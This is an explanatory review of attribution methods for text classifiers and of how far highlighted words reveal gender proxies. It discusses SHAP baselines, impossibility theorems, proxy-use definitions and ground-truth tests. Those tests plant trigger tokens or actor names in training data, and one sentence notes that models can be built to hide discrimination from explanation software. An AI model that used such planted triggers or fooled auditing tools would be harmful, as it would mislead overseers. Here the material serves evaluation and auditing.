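In an invented classifier whose embeddings have only two numbers, the embedding of "women's" is (0.5, −0.5) and the gradient at that position is (−0.6, 0.6). Input-times-gradient gives −0.3 for each dimension, or −0.6 in total, so the word counts clearly against "surgeon". However, the mean of the plain gradient is 0. It measures how the "surgeon" score would change if both numbers in the embedding rose by the same small amount, and no word in the text corresponds to such a change.

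Another common choice is the gradient's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components, which is 0.85 here. Positive and negative components can't cancel in a norm, but a norm is never negative, so the reader can't tell whether "women's" counted for or against "surgeon". If "surgery" has the embedding (−0.5, 0.5) and the same gradient, its gradient norm is also 0.85, although its input-times-gradient score is +0.6.

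Identical gradients do occur in practice. In a classifier that averages the word embeddings and applies weights to the average, like one that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained, the gradient of the log-odds is the same at every position. Every word then gets the same plain-gradient score and is highlighted equally.

Input-times-gradient products can also cancel. In a classifier that averages embeddings, this cancellation is correct because the word has no net effect. In a deeper network, positive and negative parts that cancel at one stage may have separate effects at a later stage. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore keep the two parts separate as they trace contributions back through the network.

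### The baseline and the texts used for testing

A score always compares the text with something, and a different comparison produces a different highlight. The dependence is easiest to see in a formula that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give for the usual version of SHAP on a linear model:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

For a bag of words, $\beta_i$ is the word's weight, $x_i$ is 1 if the text contains the word, and $\mu_i$ is the share of reference texts that contain it. Suppose "women's" has a weight of −1 and appears in the text being explained. If no reference text contains the word, its score is −1. If a women's hospital uses its own staff biographies as the reference and half of them contain the word, the score is −0.5. If all of them do, the score is 0. The classifier still penalises every biography for the word, but the penalty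 is now part of the baseline, which the highlights don't show.

The formula also gives a score, $-\beta_i\mu_i$, to a word that is not in the text. A classifier may rate a woman lower because her text lacks some typically male phrase, but highlighting can mark only the words she used.

Integrated gradients depends on its baseline in the same way. A token whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of exactly 0, regardless of its effect on the network's output. Using the zero embedding as the baseline avoids this for ordinary words, but the zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so the path from it to the actual input passes through inputs that weren't in the training data.

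Deleting words creates a similar problem. The classifier wasn't trained on text like "She trained in and has years of in surgery", so its output may reflect how it handles broken sentences more than how it treats women. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to the version of SHAP that fills gaps without regard to the remaining features. They also cite work showing that a developer can exploit this weakness by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that the explanation software generates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model has learned to handle inputs changed in that way.

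An alternative is to replace each removed word with one that is realistic given the other words. But if a method removes "she" from a sentence that still contains "her", the realistic replacement is "she", and the classifier's output barely changes.

In SHAP, this choice concerns how to compute $v(S)$. The interventional version replaces the missing features independently of the known ones, while the observational version takes their correlations into account. If a classifier penalises "husband" and ignores "she", and the two words always occur together in the collection, the interventional version assigns the whole penalty to "husband", while the observational version assigns half of it to "she".

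Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with health records. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index, to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with the features the model used. They suggest that the observational version could help detect a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its proxies, though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find those proxies.

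Kumar and colleagues see the choice as a catch-22, because the realistic version requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and its scores change with the list of features. If an auditor includes both a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, the sensitive feature gets a different score than it would without the duplicate, even though the model makes the same predictions. Two fairness audits of the same model can therefore produce different scores if they include different features.

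### Neighbouring words and the attention debate

In a neural network, the vector for a word also contains information from neighbouring words. This was true of the recurrent network in *Bias in Bios*, and BERT mixes the vectors again at every layer. In "women's health", for example, the vector at "health" also reflects "women's". If the network takes its evidence about gender from that vector, a large attention weight there highlights "health", which the reader sees as a medical word.

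Gradients with respect to the input embeddings avoid this mistake because they trace the influence back to the token it came from. They don't remove the interaction between words, though. If "health" counts against "surgeon" only when "women's" precedes it, the Shapley value also assigns half of the penalty to "health".

Displaced information is one reason to doubt attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace raised broader doubts in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). When they randomly shuffled the attention weights in recurrent networks trained on tasks such as text classification, the output often hardly changed. They could also construct very different weights that led to the same prediction, so two incompatible highlights would explain one decision equally well. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores. Simple networks that average word vectors without mixing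 them behaved better, which fits the idea that mixing is part of the problem.

Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion by removing attention weights. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they often had to remove many weights before the model's decision changed, although the tokens with the highest weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest.

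Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these experiments do not rule out attention as an explanation. They found that on some datasets a network with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so shuffling the weights on those datasets shows little. They also transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and it performed better than the same network trained without them. The weights had therefore captured information about which words matter. But they could also train networks to produce alternative weights, so their results don't support reading one set of weights as the explanation.

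Attention can look convincing even when it is a poor guide to which words matter most. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), crowdworkers judged the attention of a specially trained model sensible 93.3% of the time, but checking words in order of attention was a worse way to find the most influential one than checking them in random order.

Later work tried to improve attention as a measure of word importance. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds a training objective that ties the vector at each position more closely to the word there. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites evidence that multiplying an attention weight by its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone. Both papers imply that raw weights, which De-Arteaga and colleagues used to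 search for proxies, are a poor basis for highlighting words.

### What the impossibility results prove

A better formula may not fix these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

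Their theorem concerns a user who wants to infer from a score how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether it responds to small changes in one feature. The user's rule has a specificity, the chance of correctly accepting that the model does not respond, and a sensitivity, the chance of correctly detecting that it does. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. For every rule based only on the scores,

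$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

In a model with a single feature, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the model is flat around the input, with an output of 0, but its outputs far away bring the baseline average to −1. The score is then 1, although small changes to the feature have no effect. If another model also outputs 0 at the input but is steep there, and its baseline average is 0, the score is 0. Behaviour far from the input can produce any score without changing the model near the input. A score of zero therefore does not imply that the model is insensitive to the feature.

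The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks can. The theorem does not hold for linear models, which most methods describe correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The researchers did not test text, and their theorem applies to it only partly. They expect the theorem to hold for features with more than a few distinct values, but a word is either present or absent. Embeddings vary continuously, but a tiny shift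 in an embedding does not change any word, and an auditor wants to know what happens when "she" becomes "he".

Shapley values can still mislead about words. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an exact Shapley value can be 0 for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. An invented two-word example shows how a relevant word can score 0. "Women's" alone raises the log-odds for "surgeon" from 0 to 1, perhaps because it often appears in medical texts. "Surgery" alone raises them to 2, but both words together raise them only to 1. "Women's" therefore raises the log-odds by 1 when it is added first and lowers them by 1 when it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. But deleting "women's" from a biography that contains both words would raise the log-odds by 1, so occlusion would detect its influence.

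Kumar and colleagues offer arguments and counterexamples instead of a general theorem. Besides raising the problem of filling gaps, they object to the additivity axiom because it makes the Shapley value natural only for models that add up their features. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning.

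In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones, and gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. These results are for tables of data. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or supply explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

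### How defenders reply

Chen and colleagues, who include the creators of SHAP, argue that having two versions is not a fatal flaw because the right one depends on the purpose. In a test with loan data, applicants who changed the features ranked highest by the interventional version lowered their predicted risk of default much faster than those who followed the observational ranking. When the researchers looked for the genes behind a simulated drug response, the observational version found more of them. An auditor who asks which words a classifier uses should therefore choose the interventional version, while one who asks what the classifier can infer about gender has a reason to choose the observational one. This answers the objection that the choice is arbitrary, but a reader who sees only the highlighted words does not know which version produced the highlighting.

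The mathematical defence of integrated gradients is that it is the only method satisfying certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original version of this claim, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then established uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, since one of those sets includes completeness and linearity. Uniqueness under a set of axioms doesn't show that those axioms describe the properties an auditor needs.

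In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar argues that showing how a method can mislead in some scenario is no reason to abandon it. For linear and additive models, SHAP reproduces what the model does, and in his experience, which he admits is anecdotal, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture. He judges a method by whether it does more good than harm. For proxies, that is an empirical question, and researchers have since measured how often the methods find a known cue.

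Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept that no method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the baseline, perturbations and other choices along with the scores. A reader could then at least notice the women's hospital in the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, as often as necessary. For ten continuous features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Text can require far fewer. In the example of the ten weak proxies, an auditor needs only one query, with all ten words deleted, to see the probability rise from 0.475 to 0.87, but must already suspect those words.

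## Does a highlighted proxy word show that the model discriminates?

Even if an attribution score correctly measures how much the word "women's" lowered a classifier's log-odds for "surgeon", it contains no information about who uses the word. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the classifier penalised a gender or a topic.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program built from smaller computations, or components. By its definition, the model makes proxy use of gender if one of its components is strongly associated with gender and also influences the decision. An attribution score measures only influence. The association has to be measured separately, for example by counting how often women's and men's biographies contain the word.

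### Measuring both parts

To measure influence, Datta and colleagues replace a component's result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random, and record how often the decision changes. To measure the association between a component's result $X$ and the protected attribute $Z$, they use

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 0 if $X$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 if each determines the other. An auditor sets one threshold for association and one for influence, and a component that reaches both counts as a proxy in use.

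The definition applies to components, so an input that could reveal race or gender isn't automatically a proxy. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a bank knows its applicants' zip codes, which predict race, but approves applicants from a mixture of mostly white and mostly Black areas, so its rule has no association with race. Similarly, a text classifier could have a component that responds to "women's health" and "men's health" alike, because both indicate a clinical specialty. If women write the first phrase as often as men write the second, the component has no association with gender. The explanation would still highlight "women's", and a reader would probably take the word for a proxy.

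Finding the components requires access to the model's internals. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four modest requirements at once. The definition should count open use of the attribute, treat a perfect substitute like the attribute itself, disregard inputs that don't affect the output, and find no proxy use when the inputs are independent of the attribute. These requirements conflict because a proxy's effect can cancel out when the components are combined into a single function. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so the result applies to any test of proxy use built on them.

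Datta and colleagues tested their method on tables of personal data, not on text. In one test they removed the gender column from census records and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree first split the records by relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) also counts sums of terms in a linear model as components. By that definition, the ten faintly gendered words that together reversed a prediction in the earlier example could form one strong proxy. An auditor could check all 8,191 combinations of that example's thirteen words, but not all combinations of a vocabulary of thousands.

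### The same colour for a specialty and a gender

In a biography, "women's health" may indicate a specialty, the person's gender, or both. The figures below give the share of biographies that contain the phrase in two invented collections. In both collections, as in *Bias in Bios*, 90.8% of nurses and 14.8% of surgeons are women.

| What the phrase indicates | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons | All nurses | All surgeons |
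|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty | 9.2% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Gender | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

A classifier whose only feature is this phrase will be identical whichever collection it is trained on. The phrase is four times as common among nurses as among surgeons, so it lowers the log-odds for "surgeon" by about 1.4. In the first collection this penalty applies to 2.3% of surgeons of either gender, while in the second it applies to 10% of female surgeons and 1% of male surgeons. The highlights are the same in both cases, and no analysis of the classifier alone, however faithful, could show which collection it was trained on.

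An auditor with gender labels can tell the two cases apart by counting within each occupation. Counting across the whole collection would mislead, because most nurses are women, which links the phrase to women even in the first collection. Similarly, "surgery" is associated with men in *Bias in Bios* and influences the prediction, so it would count as a proxy if the thresholds were low enough. Datta and colleagues' definition lets the auditor choose the population, such as surgeons only.

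Counting can't settle cases where a phrase both reveals gender and describes real experience. "Women's health" does both if female surgeons specialise in it more often than male surgeons do. Datta and colleagues leave the decision to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert who rules on each proxy use. They note that American law doesn't treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy for race, even when the two are highly correlated. In a model trained on Japanese credit records, they found that joblessness was associated with gender, but a lender could defend its use as a business necessity. It would be harder to defend using "women's health" as a reason against classifying someone as a surgeon, since surgeons who operate on women are still surgeons.

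### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

A model that plainly uses gender may still produce equal outcomes, as Cheng and Mackey's did with separate cut-offs for women and men. De-Arteaga and colleagues found extra attention on "women" even in occupations without a gap. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that avoids lending in mostly Black areas but hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Race then no longer predicts who receives an offer, although the bank's rule still depends on a proxy for race.

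Outcomes can also be unequal when no gendered word has any influence, since even a perfect classifier reproduces the imbalance among real surgeons. Errors can be unequal too, for reasons unrelated to particular words, and then there is no word to highlight. For example, the review by Balkır and colleagues cites evidence that some privacy-protecting training methods reduce accuracy much more for under-represented groups.

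"Fairness through unawareness" therefore guarantees very little about outcomes. There is still a strong case against letting a model use gender, because doing so can harm individuals. Under the disguised lending rule, a Black applicant who wants a loan doesn't get one because of where she lives. Offering a loan to a neighbour who doesn't want one balances the group averages but doesn't help the applicant. Similarly, if the classifier mistakes a surgeon for a nurse because of the word "women's", a favourable mistake about another woman doesn't help the surgeon.

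This objection holds even if the correlation is real. Balkır and colleagues point out that the link between gender and occupation reflects real inequalities and would persist in new data, so developers can't dismiss it as an accident of sampling. Refusing to reproduce it is a moral decision. The objection is strongest when a word indicates only gender, as in the second row of the table, and weaker when the word also describes relevant experience.

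### Necessity and sufficiency

A highlight is also ambiguous about what the word does in the model. In the hateful sentence "I hate women", the word "women" should matter in one way and not in another. Without a target group the sentence wouldn't be hate speech, but merely mentioning women shouldn't make a sentence hateful. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore replace the single score with two:

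$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) \neq y \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) \neq y\big)$$

Here $c$ is a text similar to the one being explained, $a$ is the word in question, $a'$ is a replacement and $y$ is the predicted category. Necessity, $N$, is the chance that replacing the word changes the prediction. Sufficiency, $S$, is the chance that inserting the word into a text changes the prediction to $y$.

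The researchers estimate the scores by masking random groups of words and having a language model fill the gaps with one to seven tokens. They train the model only on harmless text. Otherwise the word "Muslims" might lead it to write something hateful around the word, which the classifier would correctly flag.

They tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or general abuse. They computed the scores on openly hateful template sentences, then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group. These are the results for "Muslims":

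| Training data | Sufficiency | SHAP score | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

SHAP gives almost the same score to the two classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson abuse labels, although one flags 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores differ clearly. LIME does worse, with an average score of about zero for a classifier that flags 78%. SHAP is more reliable for "women", where the three classifiers with the highest scores also flag the most harmless sentences. The comparison covers only six classifiers and two groups, so it is suggestive at most.

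The classifier trained on the Founta abuse labels had a different fault: it reacted to hostile language whatever the target. It had the lowest necessity for both groups, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and flagged 37% of hostile remarks about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The classifier with the highest necessity flagged none of these remarks.

The two scores would also distinguish between two cases with the same Shapley values. If either "husband" or "mother" alone triggers a penalty, each word has high sufficiency and low necessity, and the reverse is true if only the combination triggers it. But the researchers tested words that name a group outright. Neither score measures association, so the two imaginary collections of biographies would still give identical results.

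### Changing only the gender

Swapping the pronouns in a woman's biography leaves "women's health" in place, and nobody can say exactly how the biography would read if its subject were a man. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest change the list of numbers that BERT uses to represent the biography instead of rewriting its text.

Using biographies with gender labels, they split this list, $x$, into two parts. One part, $x^{\parallel}$, contains the information from which a linear model could predict gender. The other, $x^{\perp}$, contains everything else. To change a woman's biography, they keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace $x^{\parallel}$ with the value that a linear regression, fitted to men's biographies, predicts from $x^{\perp}$:

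$$x^{\parallel}_{\text{male}} = W_{\text{male}}\, x^{\perp} + b_{\text{male}}$$

The classifier then labels the altered representation. If the label changes, the original label depended on gender information, some of which may have come from proxies.

They applied the method to *Bias in Bios*. Of the women's biographies that the classifier correctly labelled "surgeon" after the change, it had previously labelled 10.8% "physician" and 5.7% "nurse". The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of confused occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by swapping pronouns and other gender indicators. This agreement is modest support, because a method meant to go beyond pronouns should also find things that a pronoun swap misses.

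The researchers could make a more direct comparison with artificial sentences about people's moods, because they could rewrite those sentences for the other gender. The altered representation and the rewritten sentence led to the same prediction 83% of the time when mood and gender were unrelated in the training data. When the two were linked, agreement fell to 72%, so the method was less accurate for the kind of classifier an auditor would worry about. The method also removes only linear information about gender, and it estimates an effect for the whole text without identifying the words responsible.

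### Adding attributes the model never received

Attribution methods normally score only the model's inputs, so they can't give a score to gender if the model received nothing but text. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, score features by how well they predict the model's output, and the features need not be inputs. They collect the model's past decisions $C(x)$ and fit

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

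for random subsets $J$ of the features. $G$ is the starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about the case, $F$ converts the sum into a probability, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the adjustment for learning the value of feature $j$. An auditor can add gender to the list and see how much it improves the guess.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, select résumés for IT jobs. They then added race, gender and political orientation to the explanation. All three had negligible importance, which matched the results of tests that changed only the names or political orientation in résumés. This doesn't show that the method would detect gender bias in text, since there was apparently little to detect. The evidence for detection comes from tabular data, where the researchers designed credit and criminal-justice models to hide their use of gender or race from SHAP and LIME.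 Their method still ranked the hidden attribute first in more than 89% of cases.

A high score doesn't prove that an attribute influenced the model, however. If more of the qualified applicants were men, gender could help predict the decisions of a model that ignored it. A low score can mislead too. The researchers altered a table of diabetes data so that age had no correlation with the disease. Their method then gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some, and they count this as a success. That result suits a scientist studying diabetes, but an auditor using the same method would probably find nothing wrong at the bank with the disguised lending rule, because the bank's decisions are uncorrelated with race.

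### Proxies in combination

Two facts may reveal a person's gender only when combined. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use formal logic to detect such combinations. They explain a decision with a minimal set of facts that guarantees it, whatever the person's other characteristics. The explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention gender but every real person who fits it has the same gender.

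In their example, a model approves credit for a man called Yahya. His age, savings, loan duration, marital status and reason for borrowing together guarantee the approval. He is single and wants to buy a car, and the German credit dataset they use contains no single women borrowing for a car. The explanation therefore applies only to men. A highlight would score marital status and purpose separately, and neither alone identifies his gender.

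Sonna and Grastien nevertheless conclude that the decision is fair, because a different set of facts leads to approval for women of equivalent aptitude. They argue that bias may sometimes be necessary for fairness. If two groups show the same ability in different ways, a model may have to treat their records differently. This is a serious argument against rejecting all proxies, but it depends on someone deciding which facts count as equivalent.

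However, single women do borrow money for cars, so the rule that makes Yahya's explanation suspicious reflects a coincidence in one table. Sonna and Grastien worked through examples from that table and did not test any text, where few words identify a person's gender with certainty.

### How much a single word reveals

The newest of these methods, from Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), measures the association between a feature and a protected group, which attribution scores do not measure. It checks whether any value of the feature, or any range of values, is unusually concentrated in one group. Sharma works for the online lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

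The test compares the group's share among people with a given value to a threshold

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of everyone in the data. $B$ is the minimum strength of evidence, measured by how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside it. Take the earlier invented figures, in which "husband" appears in 10% of women's biographies and 2% of men's, a ratio of 5. If half of the biographies are women's, 83% of those containing "husband" are women's. Among surgeons, where women are 14.8%, the figure is only 46%. A fixed cut-off of 75% would flag the word in the first case and miss it in the second, although the evidence is equally strong. With $B = 3$ the thresholds are 75% and 34%, and the word exceeds both.

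An average measure would barely register the word "husband". With equal numbers of women and men, Datta and colleagues' measure of association gives it 0.017 out of 1, because most biographies don't contain the word and its absence is weak evidence of gender. Sharma found the same problem in artificial data. One value appeared in about 1% of records, and 92% of those records belonged to the group, yet the value's correlation with group membership was only 0.19. In census records, an average measure linked the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" more strongly to being born in the United States than to being born in China, India or Vietnam, but the new test flagged the three Asian countries.

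For single words, an auditor could combine this test with attribution scores to cover both parts of Datta and colleagues' definition. The combination would still miss many weak proxies. If each of ten words were 1.35 times as common in women's biographies, none would come near a ratio of 3, but if they occurred independently, all ten together would be about 20 times as common. Sharma acknowledges that features can jointly reveal a group even when none does so alone. Sharma's tests used only tabular data. For language models, Sharma suggests screening each text for signs of group membership and rewriting it before it goes to the model, but has not tried this.

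## Do the methods find a cue that is known to drive the model?

Word scores are hard to check because nobody knows which words a neural network used. If a method highlights "surgery" but not "women's", it may have missed a proxy that the classifier used, or the classifier may have ignored the word. In a ground-truth test, researchers know the answer in advance because they arrange the training data so that particular words determine the label, then confirm that the classifier relies on those words. They then check whether the method ranks them first.

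Asking people to mark the important words would not work as well. Sarpong and Commey describe a benchmark that does this, and methods that did well in other tests often missed the marked words. The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have used words that no person would use, as it does when it relies on a proxy.

### Planted tokens

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues developed a test of this kind for text. They used two collections of film reviews, one of short reviews and one of long ones, and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They enlarged each collection by 20% with artificial examples, made by inserting invented tokens at random positions in ordinary texts. The label of an artificial example depended only on those tokens.

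The researchers tried three rules. In the first, and simplest, one invented token meant "toxic" and another meant "harmless". In the second, these tokens counted only if a third token was present. In the third, both tokens always appeared and their order decided the label. Real classifiers learn such combinations too. Some film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review that contains "3 out of 10", although "3" alone means nothing.

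Classifiers trained on the enlarged collections labelled at least 99.7% of new artificial examples correctly. Classifiers of the same design trained only on the original texts got 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens must have driven the decisions, because nothing else in the artificial examples predicted the label.

The table shows precision for the toxic comments. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The recurrent network is similar to the one in *Bias in Bios*.

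| Method | Recurrent: single | Recurrent: context | Recurrent: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Input-times-gradient | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
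| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 deletions | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

No method is best in every case. The gradient's norm finds almost every planted token in BERT but does badly on the recurrent network, while input-times-gradient does the reverse. A method that works with the simplest rule may not work with the others. On the long film reviews, input-times-gradient's precision for the recurrent network fell from 1.00 with a single token to 0.35 with the context rule.

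Minor settings matter as much as the choice of method. Taking the gradient's mean instead of its norm lets positive and negative values cancel, and lowers the precision for BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. LIME's precision for a single token in BERT is 1.00 with 3,000 deletions but 0.67 with 100. An auditor who applied integrated gradients to BERT with a zero baseline would usually miss a token that completely determined the prediction.

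A method can also reach a precision of about 0.5 on the two-token rules while ranking the planted tokens poorly. The gradient's norm had a precision of 0.54 for the recurrent network with the context rule, but a reader would have had to go through the 26 highest-scoring tokens, on average, to see both planted ones.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's norm for finding simple cues in BERT. The norm doesn't show the direction of a word's influence, which is why some researchers had dismissed it, but this test only measures whether a method locates the token. Each result comes from a single trained model.

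### Rarer cues

The planted tokens were much easier to learn than most proxies because they appeared in a sixth of the training examples and always predicted the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used weaker cues in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones.

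When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with their original actors, but only 54% after the researchers inserted the actor associated with negative reviews. When 1% contained one, it misclassified every review whose planted name was associated with the opposite label. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, so a proxy can affect people even when it is rare and unreliable.

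The researchers then compared the scores of a planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the planted name from the random ones better than integrated gradients did. But the researchers knew which name to look at, and a name can have an unusual score without being the most strongly highlighted word in the text.

Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, which traces the output of the network's attention back to the tokens, separated the names more clearly than LIME did. But it shares a weakness with other attention-based scores, which is that it gives a high score to the position where the network has gathered the evidence. In "4/10" it scored "10" above "4", and they warn that it could highlight a final full stop for the same reason.

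### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) made gendered words the known cue. They took 1,610 sentences about people from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his uncle". In a second, harder dataset they changed only the words for the grammatical subject, so "aunt" stayed the same.

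The classifier has to identify the version. Since every sentence appears in all three, words such as "heart" are equally common in each, and only the altered words predict the answer. The researchers measured how much of the total score falls on those words:

$$MA = \sum_j s_j h_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of word $j$, rescaled so that a sentence's scores are positive and add to 1, and $h_j$ is 1 for altered words and 0 for the rest. If a sentence has two altered words and a method gives one 0.9 and the other nothing, the result is still 0.9. The researchers chose this measure because a classifier may need only one of the two.

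The study compared eight methods: plain gradients, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, two versions of SHAP, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method. It also included two baselines, one that assigned random scores and one that scored each word by its covariance with the label in the data, without using the classifier.

On the harder dataset, most methods put less than a quarter of the score on the altered words. Results were better when every gendered word changed, partly because there were more correct words to find. Integrated gradients did best across the BERT models, and LIME and one version of SHAP were also among the best. No method matched the covariance baseline, which finds gendered words by counting words in the training data rather than by explaining the classifier.

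#### How much of BERT the researchers retrained

BERT is pretrained on a large body of text and has absorbed gender stereotypes from it. The researchers retrained different parts of BERT to see whether these stereotypes affect the explanations. The figures are accuracies on the two datasets.

| Parts trained on the new sentences | All gendered words changed | Only the subject changed |
|---|---|---|
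| None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Final layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Final layer, new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Final layer, adjusted embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Final layer, adjusted embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

When all gendered words were altered, every retrained model classified the texts almost perfectly, but the explanations differed. More of the score fell on the altered words in the two models where the researchers had replaced or adjusted the embeddings but left the attention layers unchanged. Almost all methods gave much better results on the small network, which had been trained on no other text, than on BERT. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings carry gender bias and that this bias shows up in the explanations.

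The model with adjusted attention seems to contradict them, since the researchers retrained more of it and its explanations were worse. But its embeddings may have changed very little, because the researchers used training steps 2,000 times smaller than when they adjusted only the embeddings.

#### When the score falls on "kitchen"

The researchers illustrate the bias with the sentence "She prepares dinner in the kitchen while he is outside fixing the car." A biased model might use "kitchen" or "car", although neither word predicts the label in their data. Near-perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out. In an invented example, "she" adds 5 to the log-odds for "female" over "male", "he" subtracts 5, and "kitchen" adds 0.5. The classifier correctly labels both the "she" and "he" versions of a sentence about a kitchen, but "kitchen" shifts its output toward "female" each time.

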